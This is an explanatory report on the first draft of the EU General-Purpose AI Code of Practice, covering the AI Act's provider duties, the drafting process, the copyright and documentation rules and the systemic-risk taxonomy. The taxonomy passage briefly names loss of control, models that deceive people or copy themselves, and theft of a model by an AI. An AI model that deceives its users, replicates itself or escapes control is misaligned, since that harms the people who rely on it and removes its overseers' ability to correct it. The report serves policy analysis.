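# The First Draft of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, November 2024

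## Who wrote the first draft, under what law, and what followed it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. It describes how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft on 14 November 2024. Two more drafts followed, and the final Code appeared on 10 July 2025.

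Thirteen outside experts wrote the first draft in about six weeks. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has 36 pages and 22 top-level promises, called Measures. It is visibly unfinished, with boxes headed "open question" where the experts wanted advice before going further.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act places its duties on the provider, the company or body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current wording of the four duties that apply to every provider. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model and give it to the authorities on request. It must give downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright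 law. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. The two documentation duties do not apply to open-source models whose weights and architecture are public, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk is a legal term for a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page lists four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk: to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make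 it misbehave); to assess and mitigate the systemic risks; to report serious incidents without undue delay; and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

A model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities". These can't be measured directly, so the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^25, which is about the threshold.

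Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above the threshold may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can move the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition, or once the provider knows that it will.

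### What signing a code changes

Articles 53 and 55 do not specify details such as how thorough an evaluation must be or what an adequate copyright policy contains. The Act leaves much of the detail to codes of practice. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* page, the AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" such codes, which should cover at least the duties in those two articles and contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate".

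No provider has to sign the Code. A provider that does, called a Signatory, may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. Unlike a code, a harmonised standard gives providers that follow it a presumption of conformity with the law. In the preamble of the first draft, Signatories recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act". The experts added that a gap in the Code would not excuse a provider from dealing with a systemic risk.

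Providers that refuse to sign the Code still have to meet the duties, because those come from the Act. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing therefore mainly gives a provider a known way to comply, and some goodwill. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodger (2025) report that the AI Office promised Signatories a more lenient approach to proceedings and fines. Providers whose models pose no systemic risk may limit their adherence to the Article 53 duties.

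The Commission can give a code "general validity" across the EU by a formal act. It could also have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, so companies had a reason to help finish one.

### The authors and their first six weeks

The AI Office appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They worked unpaid.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
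|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical mitigation of systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance of systemic risk | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

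The best known were Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montréal, and Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Most of the others came from computer science or research on AI governance. Only the copyright rules were written by lawyers. More than half of the thirteen worked at institutions outside the EU.

The experts drew on nearly 430 submissions to a public consultation, a separate AI Office workshop for providers, and earlier international texts such as the G7 Code of Conduct and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Around 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments joined the wider process as participants or observers.

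The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists working-group meetings soon after publication, from 18 to 21 November, followed by a plenary on 22 November and a deadline of 28 November for written comments.

### Six principles and an empty third level

The chairs opened the draft with six principles. The Code should fit EU law and values, as well as the AI Act and international approaches, including the metrics of national AI safety institutes. Its demands should be proportionate to the risk and to the size of the provider, with simpler ways of complying for small companies and start-ups. It should also be "future-proof" and help the field of AI safety grow, for instance by getting providers to share safety infrastructure and good practice.

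The draft explains proportionality to risk in the most detail. A rule should be suitable for its purpose, necessary for it, and no more burdensome than the purpose justifies. The chairs suggested "if-then" requirements as one way to achieve this: if an assessment finds that a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, with indicators Z to show that they are. Rules should also be hard to circumvent and specific enough for a provider to know what satisfies them.

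The demand for precise indicators is hard to reconcile with future-proofing, because such indicators go out of date quickly when models change every few months. The chairs therefore had the Code refer to sources that are updated separately, such as incident databases, consensus standards and AI Office guidance, and made the lower levels of the text quicker to update than the upper ones.

The Code was meant to have three levels. A Measure states a general promise, a Sub-Measure states a specific step, and a key performance indicator (KPI) shows that the provider has taken the step. The first draft contains no KPIs, and some Measures have no Sub-Measures. The chairs attributed this to a lack of time and called it "not a final decision". Because the KPIs were missing, commenters in November 2024 had to judge promises without knowing how anyone would check them.

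The rules on systemic risk also rest on the assumption, which the chairs stated twice, that only a small number of models and providers would fall into the class. The chairs wrote that if the numbers grew, later drafts might need significant changes, perhaps a system of tiers that concentrated on the models with the largest risks. The assumption was fragile from the start, because training runs keep growing while the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. The Commission still referred to "a small number of providers" when it announced the second and third drafts.

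### From the second draft to the final Code

The second draft came five weeks after the first and was 66 pages long, up from 36. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the experts had received 354 written submissions on the first draft. They renamed the top-level promises "Commitments", used "Measures" for the level below, and added the first sample KPIs under those. The third draft came in four separate documents. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes it as more streamlined.

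| Text | Date | Feedback behind it | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | nearly 430 consultation submissions | 22 Measures, no KPIs |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 354 submissions on the first draft | 21 Commitments, sample KPIs |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | comments on the second draft, due 15 January | 18 Commitments (2 for all providers, 16 for systemic risk), KPIs dropped |
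| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | comments on the third draft, due 30 March | three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, Safety and Security |

Key performance indicators (KPIs) appeared in only one draft, and only as examples. The final Code has none, which the Act permits because it asks for indicators only "as appropriate". The first draft's plan to require separate proof under each step was never carried out, and the Measures themselves now state whatever a Signatory has to show.

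### Complaints about the process

The first round was rushed, as the chairs conceded. They wrote that there had been "insufficient time to produce detailed proposals" with the care these would need. Commenters had two weeks, and the first working group met four days after publication, with a weekend in between. The chairs explained that they wanted to share their thinking early and that this was only the first of several rounds. They also had little time to spare, because the Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. Later comment periods were longer but still short, at 27 days for the second draft, across Christmas and New Year, and 19 days for the third. The final Code still missed the legal deadline by more than two months.

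A second complaint was that providers had better access to the chairs. They had their own workshops with them, starting before the first draft, while everyone else had large working-group meetings and a web form. Article 56 partly supports this distinction, since the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society, academia and downstream providers "may support the process". Providers are also the only ones who can sign. The Commission said in December 2024 that all plenary participants would get the minutes of the provider workshops. In March 2025 it announced that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry. These were real concessions, but the second came with the third draft, when most of the structure was already in place.

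The sharper criticism concerns the later rounds. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, published a report on the companies' privileged access in April 2025, after the third draft. Torchio and Goodger also cite experts from the working groups who complained of a distinct lack of transparency from the Commission in the final months. Those experts said the change came around the third draft and that the early stage had been different, so their complaint does not apply to November 2024. Torchio and Goodger conclude that the Commission handled the drafting skilfully for the most part, but that companies won significant concessions towards the end. Their brief acknowledges help from two organisations that campaign on AI safety, which gives its fairly mild verdict on the process more weight.

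### Signatures and enforcement

Twenty-six companies signed the final Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

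New models had to comply with those duties from 2 August 2025, but enforcement could begin only on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines run up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) adds that the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream providers with complaints about the models they build on.

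The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On his reading, the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. If he is right, the voluntary Code has become the standard even for companies that never signed it.

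Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they guard against theft of the model by people or by an AI, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She named no companies, but said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine.

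## Documentation and copyright rules for all providers

Measures 1 to 5 of the first draft applied to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, whether or not the model posed systemic risk. Measures 1 and 2 covered documentation, and Measures 3 to 5 covered copyright. These five measures were the most finished part of the draft, since their rules were already fairly specific and the chairs left only one question open.

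### Who gets which information

Measures 1 and 2 restated the Act's two documentation duties, one towards the authorities and one towards downstream providers. In the text that the European Commission published, a single table covers both, with a tick for each recipient. Four of its rows show how the chairs divided the information:

| Subject | For the AI Office and downstream providers | For the AI Office only |
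|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Type of model, context size (how much input it can take at once), number of parameters | Number and types of layers |
| Training data | How the provider acquired and processed the data, share from each source | Number of data points, methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias |
| Compute | Nothing | Hardware, training time, number of operations |
| Energy | Nothing | Energy used and its source, location of the hardware, estimated emissions |

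Test results also went to the AI Office alone, and a provider that had run no tests had to admit it.

The chairs were most prescriptive about the acceptable use policy, in which a provider tells users what they may do with its model. The policy had to contain ten elements:

- its purpose
- its scope
- the main intended uses and users
- permitted uses, including any high-risk ones
- forbidden uses
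- security rules for users
- how and why the provider monitors use, and what that means for privacy
- the grounds for warnings and suspensions
- the grounds for closing an account
- an acknowledgement that downstream providers have read and accepted the policy

The Act only asks a provider to document whatever acceptable use policies apply to the model. It does not prescribe their contents.

### From an open question to a form

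The open question was how the Code should "provide greater detail" on the items in the table. The AI Office repeated this question in its survey for written comments, and also asked providers which items would be most burdensome and which they already published. One completed survey is public, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) by COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain.

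The chairs first responded by asking for much more information. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* expanded each row into a list. Providers would have had to identify their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. They would also have had to name the organisations that managed their data annotators, give the number and location of those workers, and name any AI model that had generated synthetic training data. The energy row added emissions in tonnes of CO2.

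Three months later, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) removed most of this. It replaced the lists with a Model Documentation Form, which has tick-boxes and recommended lengths, such as 20 words for the architecture. It dropped the entries for the crawlers' identifiers, the annotation firms and the emissions. Providers need only link to their acceptable use policy or state that none exists.

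In the final Code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) keeps the form but makes some answers less precise for certain readers. Model providers give the AI Office the number of parameters to two significant figures, but give downstream providers a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. The AI Office must state a legal basis and a purpose for each request, and may ask only for what it strictly needs.

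Under the first draft, downstream providers would have learned what share of the training data came from each source. The second draft reserved that figure for the AI Office, and the final form omits it. The form also omits test results, so only providers of models with systemic risk must document them, under a separate chapter. However, if downstream providers need more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the model's provider must now normally answer within 14 days.

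### Open-source and modified models

The chairs did not mention the Act's documentation exemption for open-source models in the first draft's rules for all providers, so a developer could easily have concluded that Measures 1 and 2 applied to every open model. The second draft set out the exemption with all its conditions. The developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, and the licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The copyright rules apply to open-source models too.

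A company that modifies someone else's model is responsible only for the modification. If a firm fine-tunes a general model on medical texts, for example, it would document that training and apply its copyright policy to those texts, but would not have to account for the original model's data. The first draft included this rule in its recitals and copyright measures. The final Transparency chapter keeps it for modifiers that count as providers under the Act, and the form has a field for the name of the original model.

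### What EU copyright law allows

Training a model involves copying works, which in the EU normally requires the rightsholder's permission. The text and data mining exception, in Article 4 of Directive 2019/790, allows copying without permission for automated analysis of text and data if the person copying has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not reserved this use "in an appropriate manner". For material on the public web, a machine-readable notice is one appropriate way to opt out. Once a rightsholder opts out, a provider needs permission to mine the work. Opt-outs do not apply to mining for scientific research, which has its own exception.

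Article 53 of the AI Act builds on this by requiring a provider's copyright policy, in particular, to identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The chairs also repeated a recital of the Act under which this duty applies wherever the training takes place, so a company that trains its model in California needs such a policy before it sells the model in Europe. The copyright texts of the third draft and the final Code do not repeat the recital, but it remains in the Act.

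### The copyright rules of the first draft

Measure 3 required providers to have a copyright policy covering the model's whole life, with named people responsible for it. Before signing a contract for a dataset, a provider had to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence". The chairs encouraged providers to ask how the supplier had dealt with opt-outs.

Measure 3 also required providers to take reasonable steps against infringing output in products built on their models. The chairs encouraged providers to avoid overfitting, where a model learns its training examples so closely that it can reproduce them. The chairs also suggested that providers contract with downstream companies only if those companies promised to prevent repeated output "identical or recognisably similar to protected works". Small and medium-sized firms were exempt from these rules on output.

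Measure 4 covered collecting data from the web. Providers had to make their crawlers follow robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors may not access. For other machine-readable opt-outs, they only had to make best efforts to comply, guided by industry standards. If the Commission invited them to discussions on new opt-out standards, they had to take part, although this was optional for smaller firms. They had to take reasonable measures to keep their crawlers off pirate sites, for instance by using the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List.

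Measure 5 required providers to publish the names of their crawlers and how they complied with opt-outs. Website owners need the names to block specific crawlers in a robots.txt file. The AI Office could ask for records of data sources and of permissions to use protected works. The draft only encouraged providers to set up a contact point and a complaints procedure for rightsholders.

### A search engine and a training crawler

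Suppose a company runs one crawler for its search engine and another to collect training data. A newspaper wants readers from the search engine but does not want its articles used to train a model, so it blocks the training crawler in robots.txt. Sub-Measure 4.1 requires the training crawler to stay away. Under Sub-Measure 4.2, the company must also make sure that the block does not make the newspaper harder to find in its search results.

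If the company uses one crawler for both search and training, the newspaper has to allow it or block it completely. Blocking it protects the articles from training but also keeps the search engine from reading them. Sub-Measure 4.2 made the company responsible for solving this problem, probably by splitting the crawler in two or recognising a separate signal for training. Without such a rule, the newspaper would lose readers by opting out, and many publishers would presumably not opt out.

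COMMUNIA objected that crawlers can have several purposes and that the line between search and AI is blurred. It's hard to say, for instance, whether an AI-written answer above the search results counts as search or AI. The association preferred opt-outs that distinguish between uses, so that a site could refuse training and still allow indexing.

The wording of 4.2 was also too broad. It covered any "crawler exclusion", even one aimed at the search crawler itself, and a search engine can hardly keep a page findable if it may not read it. The chairs corrected this in the second draft by limiting the rule to exclusions aimed at training crawlers, but they also reduced it from a duty to an encouragement. The final Code encourages companies only to avoid direct harm to a site's "indexing", which is narrower than findability because a page can stay in the index and still drop in the search results.

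### How the copyright rules changed

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) simplified the copyright rules, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) then tightened several of them. Every version of the code included the duty to obey robots.txt.

| Rule | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
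|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from others | Reasonable checks before a contract | Assurances from the supplier; random samples if these fall short | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No rule |
| Infringing output | Reasonable measures; smaller firms exempt | Best efforts against overfitting; ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts against repeated infringement; ban, except for open-source models | Technical safeguards; ban, or a warning to users of open-source models |
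| Other machine-readable opt-outs | Best efforts | Best efforts | Best efforts, for agreed protocols | Duty, for agreed protocols |
| Search visibility | Duty | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged, for indexing |
| Pirate sites | Reasonable measures | Reasonable measures against widely known sites | Reasonable efforts against officially recognised sites | Duty to exclude officially recognised sites |
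| Information on crawlers | Publish | Publish | Reasonable measures to inform rightsholders | Publish, with automatic notice of changes |
| Complaints | Encouraged | Duty, except for smaller firms | Duty for all | Duty for all, with diligent handling |
| Records of sources and permissions | Duty | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule |

The rules on output and complaints clearly became stricter. Those on pirate sites and on other opt-outs are firmer but cover less. A provider must now exclude a pirate site, but only if a court or public authority in the European Economic Area has recognised it as a persistent, commercial-scale infringer. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rightsholders' alliance, criticised a similar limit in its *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, because it left companies free to scrape any pirate site that no authority had yet recognised.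 The final Code also forbids providers from getting around paywalls, a rule that first appeared in the third draft.

The second draft made joining talks on opt-out standards voluntary. It also replaced the contract clause for downstream companies with a ban in the provider's own terms on infringing uses.

The biggest loss for rightsholders is the check on third-party datasets, which was strictest in the second draft. Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) criticised the third draft for concentrating on crawled data. The final Code contains only a reminder that copyright law still applies to material that third parties have scraped, so a Signatory that buys a scraped dataset makes no specific promise about how the seller treated opt-outs.

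This also weakens the complaints procedure. The first two drafts let rightsholders complain about the use of their works. From the third draft on, complaints concern a Signatory's failure to meet its commitments under the Code, so an author whose novel reached the model through a bought dataset may have no breach to complain about.

Little remains of the first draft's provisions on recording data sources and permissions. The documentation form asks how a provider obtained the rights to data from third parties, unless its public training summary already explains this. Most open-source developers do not have to fill in the form.

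### Beyond the AI Act or short of copyright law?

Few organisations commented under their own names on only the first draft. The survey answers and the names of speakers at the working group's meeting on 21 November 2024 were confidential. *AI code of practice* (2024), by Culture Action Europe, a cultural network that took part, reports the arguments without naming the speakers.

Technology companies told the meeting that they were there to finish the Act's rules, "nothing more, nothing less". They said the AI Office was "not a copyright enforcer" and considered it almost impossible to predict infringing output. Rightsholders wanted much more than the draft offered, including full traceability of datasets, licensing arrangements and compensation for past unauthorised use.

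In *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), the law firm Freshfields agreed with the companies on one point, that the draft as a whole "introduces new obligations not included in the AI Act". CCIA Europe, a trade group for technology companies, made the same complaint about copyright when the second draft came out, but its *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024) also described that draft as worse than the first in critical areas.

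The charge of overreach is weak for most of the copyright rules. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with all EU copyright law, and opt-outs are just one part that it mentions "in particular". A rule against pirate sites fits this duty because the text and data mining exception requires lawful access. Checks on datasets also fit, because a provider that trains on a bought dataset makes its own copies.

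The charge is stronger against the contract clause, which would have made providers police other companies. COMMUNIA wanted all the rules on downstream output removed. Its *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) pointed out that output similar to a protected work is not always infringing, since a user may be quoting or writing a parody, and that open-source projects often have no stable group of maintainers who could enforce such terms. The final Code meets part of this objection, because its safeguards target only output that reproduces training content "in an infringing manner". The duty on search visibility also had little support in Article 53. In the second draft, the chairs cited a recital of the copyright directive, under which an opt-out from mining should not affect other uses.

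Rightsholders had the better argument on opt-outs. The law accepts any appropriate form of reservation, but the first draft's only firm requirement was that providers obey robots.txt. COMMUNIA explained that this is a poor tool because only whoever controls a website can edit the file, and that is often not the author or musician. The protocol also has no general way to refuse AI training, so a site must block crawlers one by one. COMMUNIA disagreed with rightsholders about output and wanted the Watch List removed because it records allegations, not findings, so its agreement with them on robots.txt carries some weight. At the meeting, the companies replied that opt-outs for individual works were not technically feasible.

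COMMUNIA also pointed out that the draft did not define what an opt-out does once a provider has already copied the work. COMMUNIA proposed that providers remove the work from their datasets and leave it out of new models, without having to make existing models "unlearn" it. The final Code does not settle this either.

These rules do not change anyone's rights under copyright law. Peukert and Castets-Renard state in the final chapter that following the Code does not amount to complying with that law. A Signatory can meet all its commitments under the Code and still lose a copyright case. Rightsholders whose opt-outs fall outside the agreed protocols may have to bring such a case themselves.

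Rightsholders' groups liked the next two drafts even less. A coalition complained in the *Right holders' joint letter on the Second Draft Code of Practice* (2025) that the chairs had acknowledged its comments on the first draft but had not fairly reflected them. Two months later, *Coalition of EU Creators and Rightsholders Raises Serious Concerns* (2025), published by IFPI, the recording industry's federation, said that having no code would be better than the third draft.

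The final text partly met them. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* describes "notable gains" over the earlier versions. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, CCIA Europe complained that the rules on complaints and opt-outs had worsened.

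## Which dangers the draft counted as systemic risks

The rest of the first draft applied only to providers of models with systemic risk, which are mostly models above the compute threshold. The Act requires these providers to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", so their workload depends heavily on which risks count as systemic. Measure 6 set out the chairs' first proposal for which risks to include.

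### What the definition requires

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to one of five protected interests. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale into the products that other companies build.

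These conditions are too open-ended to produce a list of systemic risks. The five protected interests cover almost any serious harm, and the Act sets no threshold for "significant" or "at scale". "Specific to" is even harder to interpret, and Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish three readings of it in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*.

On the strictest reading of the Act, a type of danger counts as a systemic risk only if it is found solely in the most advanced models. That would exclude nearly everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. On the loosest reading, the danger only has to come from something the advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if weaker models can do it too. Discrimination and invented facts would then count. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loosest reading, but they think the law supports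 one in between, which requires the probability and severity of harm, taken together, to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. They point out that the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, and that the AI Office's guidelines treat these capabilities as particular to the most advanced models.

Suppose a new model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, which earlier models could not do. That danger is specific to the new model. If the model also ranks job applicants with foreign names lower, as earlier models did, hundreds of recruitment products may pass this bias on to millions of people. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues consider correct, the bias is not a systemic risk, however much harm it does, because it is not specific to the new model.

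The reference to the EU market raises a similar problem, because discrimination violates people's dignity whether or not it affects trade. Hacker and colleagues argue that fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, so harm to those rights can count as an impact on the market, but they concede that the wording is not conclusive.

Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and discriminatory content. It also lists concerns from international discussions, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. Some of these risks are hard to reconcile with the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. The Act left classifying them to the Code, which was to "help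 to establish a risk taxonomy".

### Six types of risk

In the text that the European Commission published, Signatories had to treat the following as systemic risks:

- **Cyber offence:** offensive capabilities such as finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** help with designing, acquiring or using such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** the inability to control powerful autonomous models.
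- **Automated AI research:** the use of models to speed up AI development, with unpredictable results.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** large-scale manipulation or disinformation, for instance to interfere in elections.
- **Large-scale discrimination:** illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies.

Providers could add other risks. The chairs suggested major accidents, large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance, among others.

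The taxonomy also described the nature of a risk along eight dimensions, such as who drives it and how fast it develops. It sorted the sources of risk into three kinds. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as planning far ahead or copying itself. Propensities are how it tends to behave, such as whether it is biased or deceives people. "Affordances and socio-technical context" covers conditions around the model, such as its access to tools, how many people use it and how well society can cope with misuse.

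The chairs did not work through an example. If a criminal gang used a model to break into hospital computers, a provider might classify the risk like this:

| Part of the taxonomy | Classification |
|---|---|
| Type | Cyber offence |
| Origin | Model capabilities |
| Actor | Group |
| Intent | Intentional |
| Novelty | Precedented, since gangs already attack hospitals |
| Probability and severity | High expected impact |
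| Velocity | Sudden |
| Visibility | Hidden until the computers fail |
| Course of events | Cascading, if nearby hospitals are overwhelmed |
| Capabilities | Cyber-offensive skills, long-horizon planning |
| Propensities | Lack of reliability and security |
| Affordances and context | Access to tools, removable guardrails, vulnerable hospital software |

When identifying risks, Signatories had to use the six types but could ignore the rest of the taxonomy. The sources became relevant later, when a provider analysed how a risk might come about. An attack by a gang needs different safeguards from an accidental failure, but the chairs had not yet written any rule that depended on this difference. They dropped the separate list of dimensions in the second draft.

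The First Draft left open which criteria make a risk systemic, which risks to add to the main list first, and how the taxonomy should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of real people made without their consent). The last question was awkward because the harm is severe and well documented, but image models much less advanced than the frontier models can cause it too.

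### Speculative dangers and documented harms

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, considered the list the weakest part of the draft. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that the list favoured remote dangers over more likely ones and almost entirely missed the main danger, unintentional harm from companies using immature AI on a huge scale. The company compared such harm to the global computer outage caused by the security firm CrowdStrike. AI-written code in critical software could fail in the same way, as could a model that summarises people's histories to decide who receives unemployment benefit.

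Hugging Face also objected to each type of risk. It called loss of control speculative, with no clear definition or account of how the harm would happen. It considered weapons risks remote, and thought manipulation depended too much on context to be measured in a model. It said automated AI research was "not in itself a risk" and could at most contribute to other risks. It saw a better basis for including cyber offence and discrimination, but doubted that providers could link them to measurable features of a model outside a particular use.

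Hugging Face suspected that the chairs had chosen risks that the largest developers already covered in their own safety policies, because those companies would agree to them most easily. It expected smaller developers to suffer, since they rely on shared research and there was little scientific consensus on these risks. The company wanted independent researchers to define and study the risks, perhaps coordinated by the AI Office's scientific panel, and developers to supply information.

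Hugging Face has an interest in this argument because it hosts open models. Rules against deliberate misuse are hardest on these models, since their developers lose control of them on release. The company's suspicion about the list's origin is only partly convincing. Recital 110 mentions five of the six types almost by name and also refers to models that train other models, so the chairs had a legal basis for all six. But the recital also mentions accidents, critical sectors and privacy, which the chairs left to each provider's discretion, so Hugging Face's criticism of the list's omissions is stronger than its criticism of the risks included.

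The draft's view of loss of control is also outdated, because powerful autonomous models are no longer hypothetical, though the worst outcomes still are. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe AI agents, which pursue complex goals with limited human oversight, as mainstream products that companies widely use to write software and run business activities.

CDT Europe (2024), a Brussels group that works on human rights in technology policy, shared many of Hugging Face's objections. It welcomed that the list was open-ended, but expected providers to concentrate on the listed risks. It saw little evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of cyberattacks or weapons compared with existing technology, whereas research had repeatedly found bias in general-purpose models. It also objected to discrimination being listed last.

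CDT Europe wanted to remove both qualifiers from "large-scale illegal discrimination". It argued that "large-scale" could lead providers to neglect small minorities, who most need protection from discrimination. The chairs had not required any other risk to be illegal, and it's unclear how discrimination law applies to AI models. The group proposed covering bias in any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, a test from EU data protection law.

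It also recommended that the chairs add child abuse material, intimate imagery, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance. On privacy, it cited research showing that models memorise more of their training data as they grow. This matters legally because a risk that increases with a model's capacity is easier to classify as specific to the most advanced models.

CDT Europe also worried that vague categories would lead providers to censor too much. Every election campaign tries to persuade people, and the analysis behind a vaccine can resemble the analysis behind a biological weapon. Filters against child abuse material could also block sex education. The group therefore wanted the list to include more risks and define each one more narrowly.

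The chairs could answer the complaint about speculation with the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under that definition, an unlikely catastrophe can be a greater risk than a frequent minor harm. They wrote in the first draft that rules should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm", and in the second they cited the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. CDT Europe accepted that severity counts as well as likelihood, but asked the chairs to show how they had weighed the two. The drafts contain no such calculation.

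### What scholars counted

At about the same time, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) published a literature review, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They searched three academic databases for work on AI that used terms such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic risk" or "societal harm", and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts and kept 112 documents for a closer check, which left 86 for the review.

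The review found 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. It also found 50 sources of risk, from biased training data to competition between states.

All of the first draft's six types except automated AI research have a clear counterpart among the 13 categories. That exception supports Hugging Face's view that automated AI research isn't a harm in itself. The draft had no separate type for economic disruption, environmental damage or concentration of power. The review also describes systemic risks as usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden event.

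The review provides limited evidence. It records which risks academics discussed, but does not rank them or judge whether they are plausible. Its categories come from a rapid first reading, and many of the documents had not been peer reviewed. Its search terms, if anything, favoured extreme risks, and Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks. Discrimination and fundamental rights still came up as separate categories, so scholars were clearly not limiting systemic risk to catastrophes.

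### Criteria and a second list

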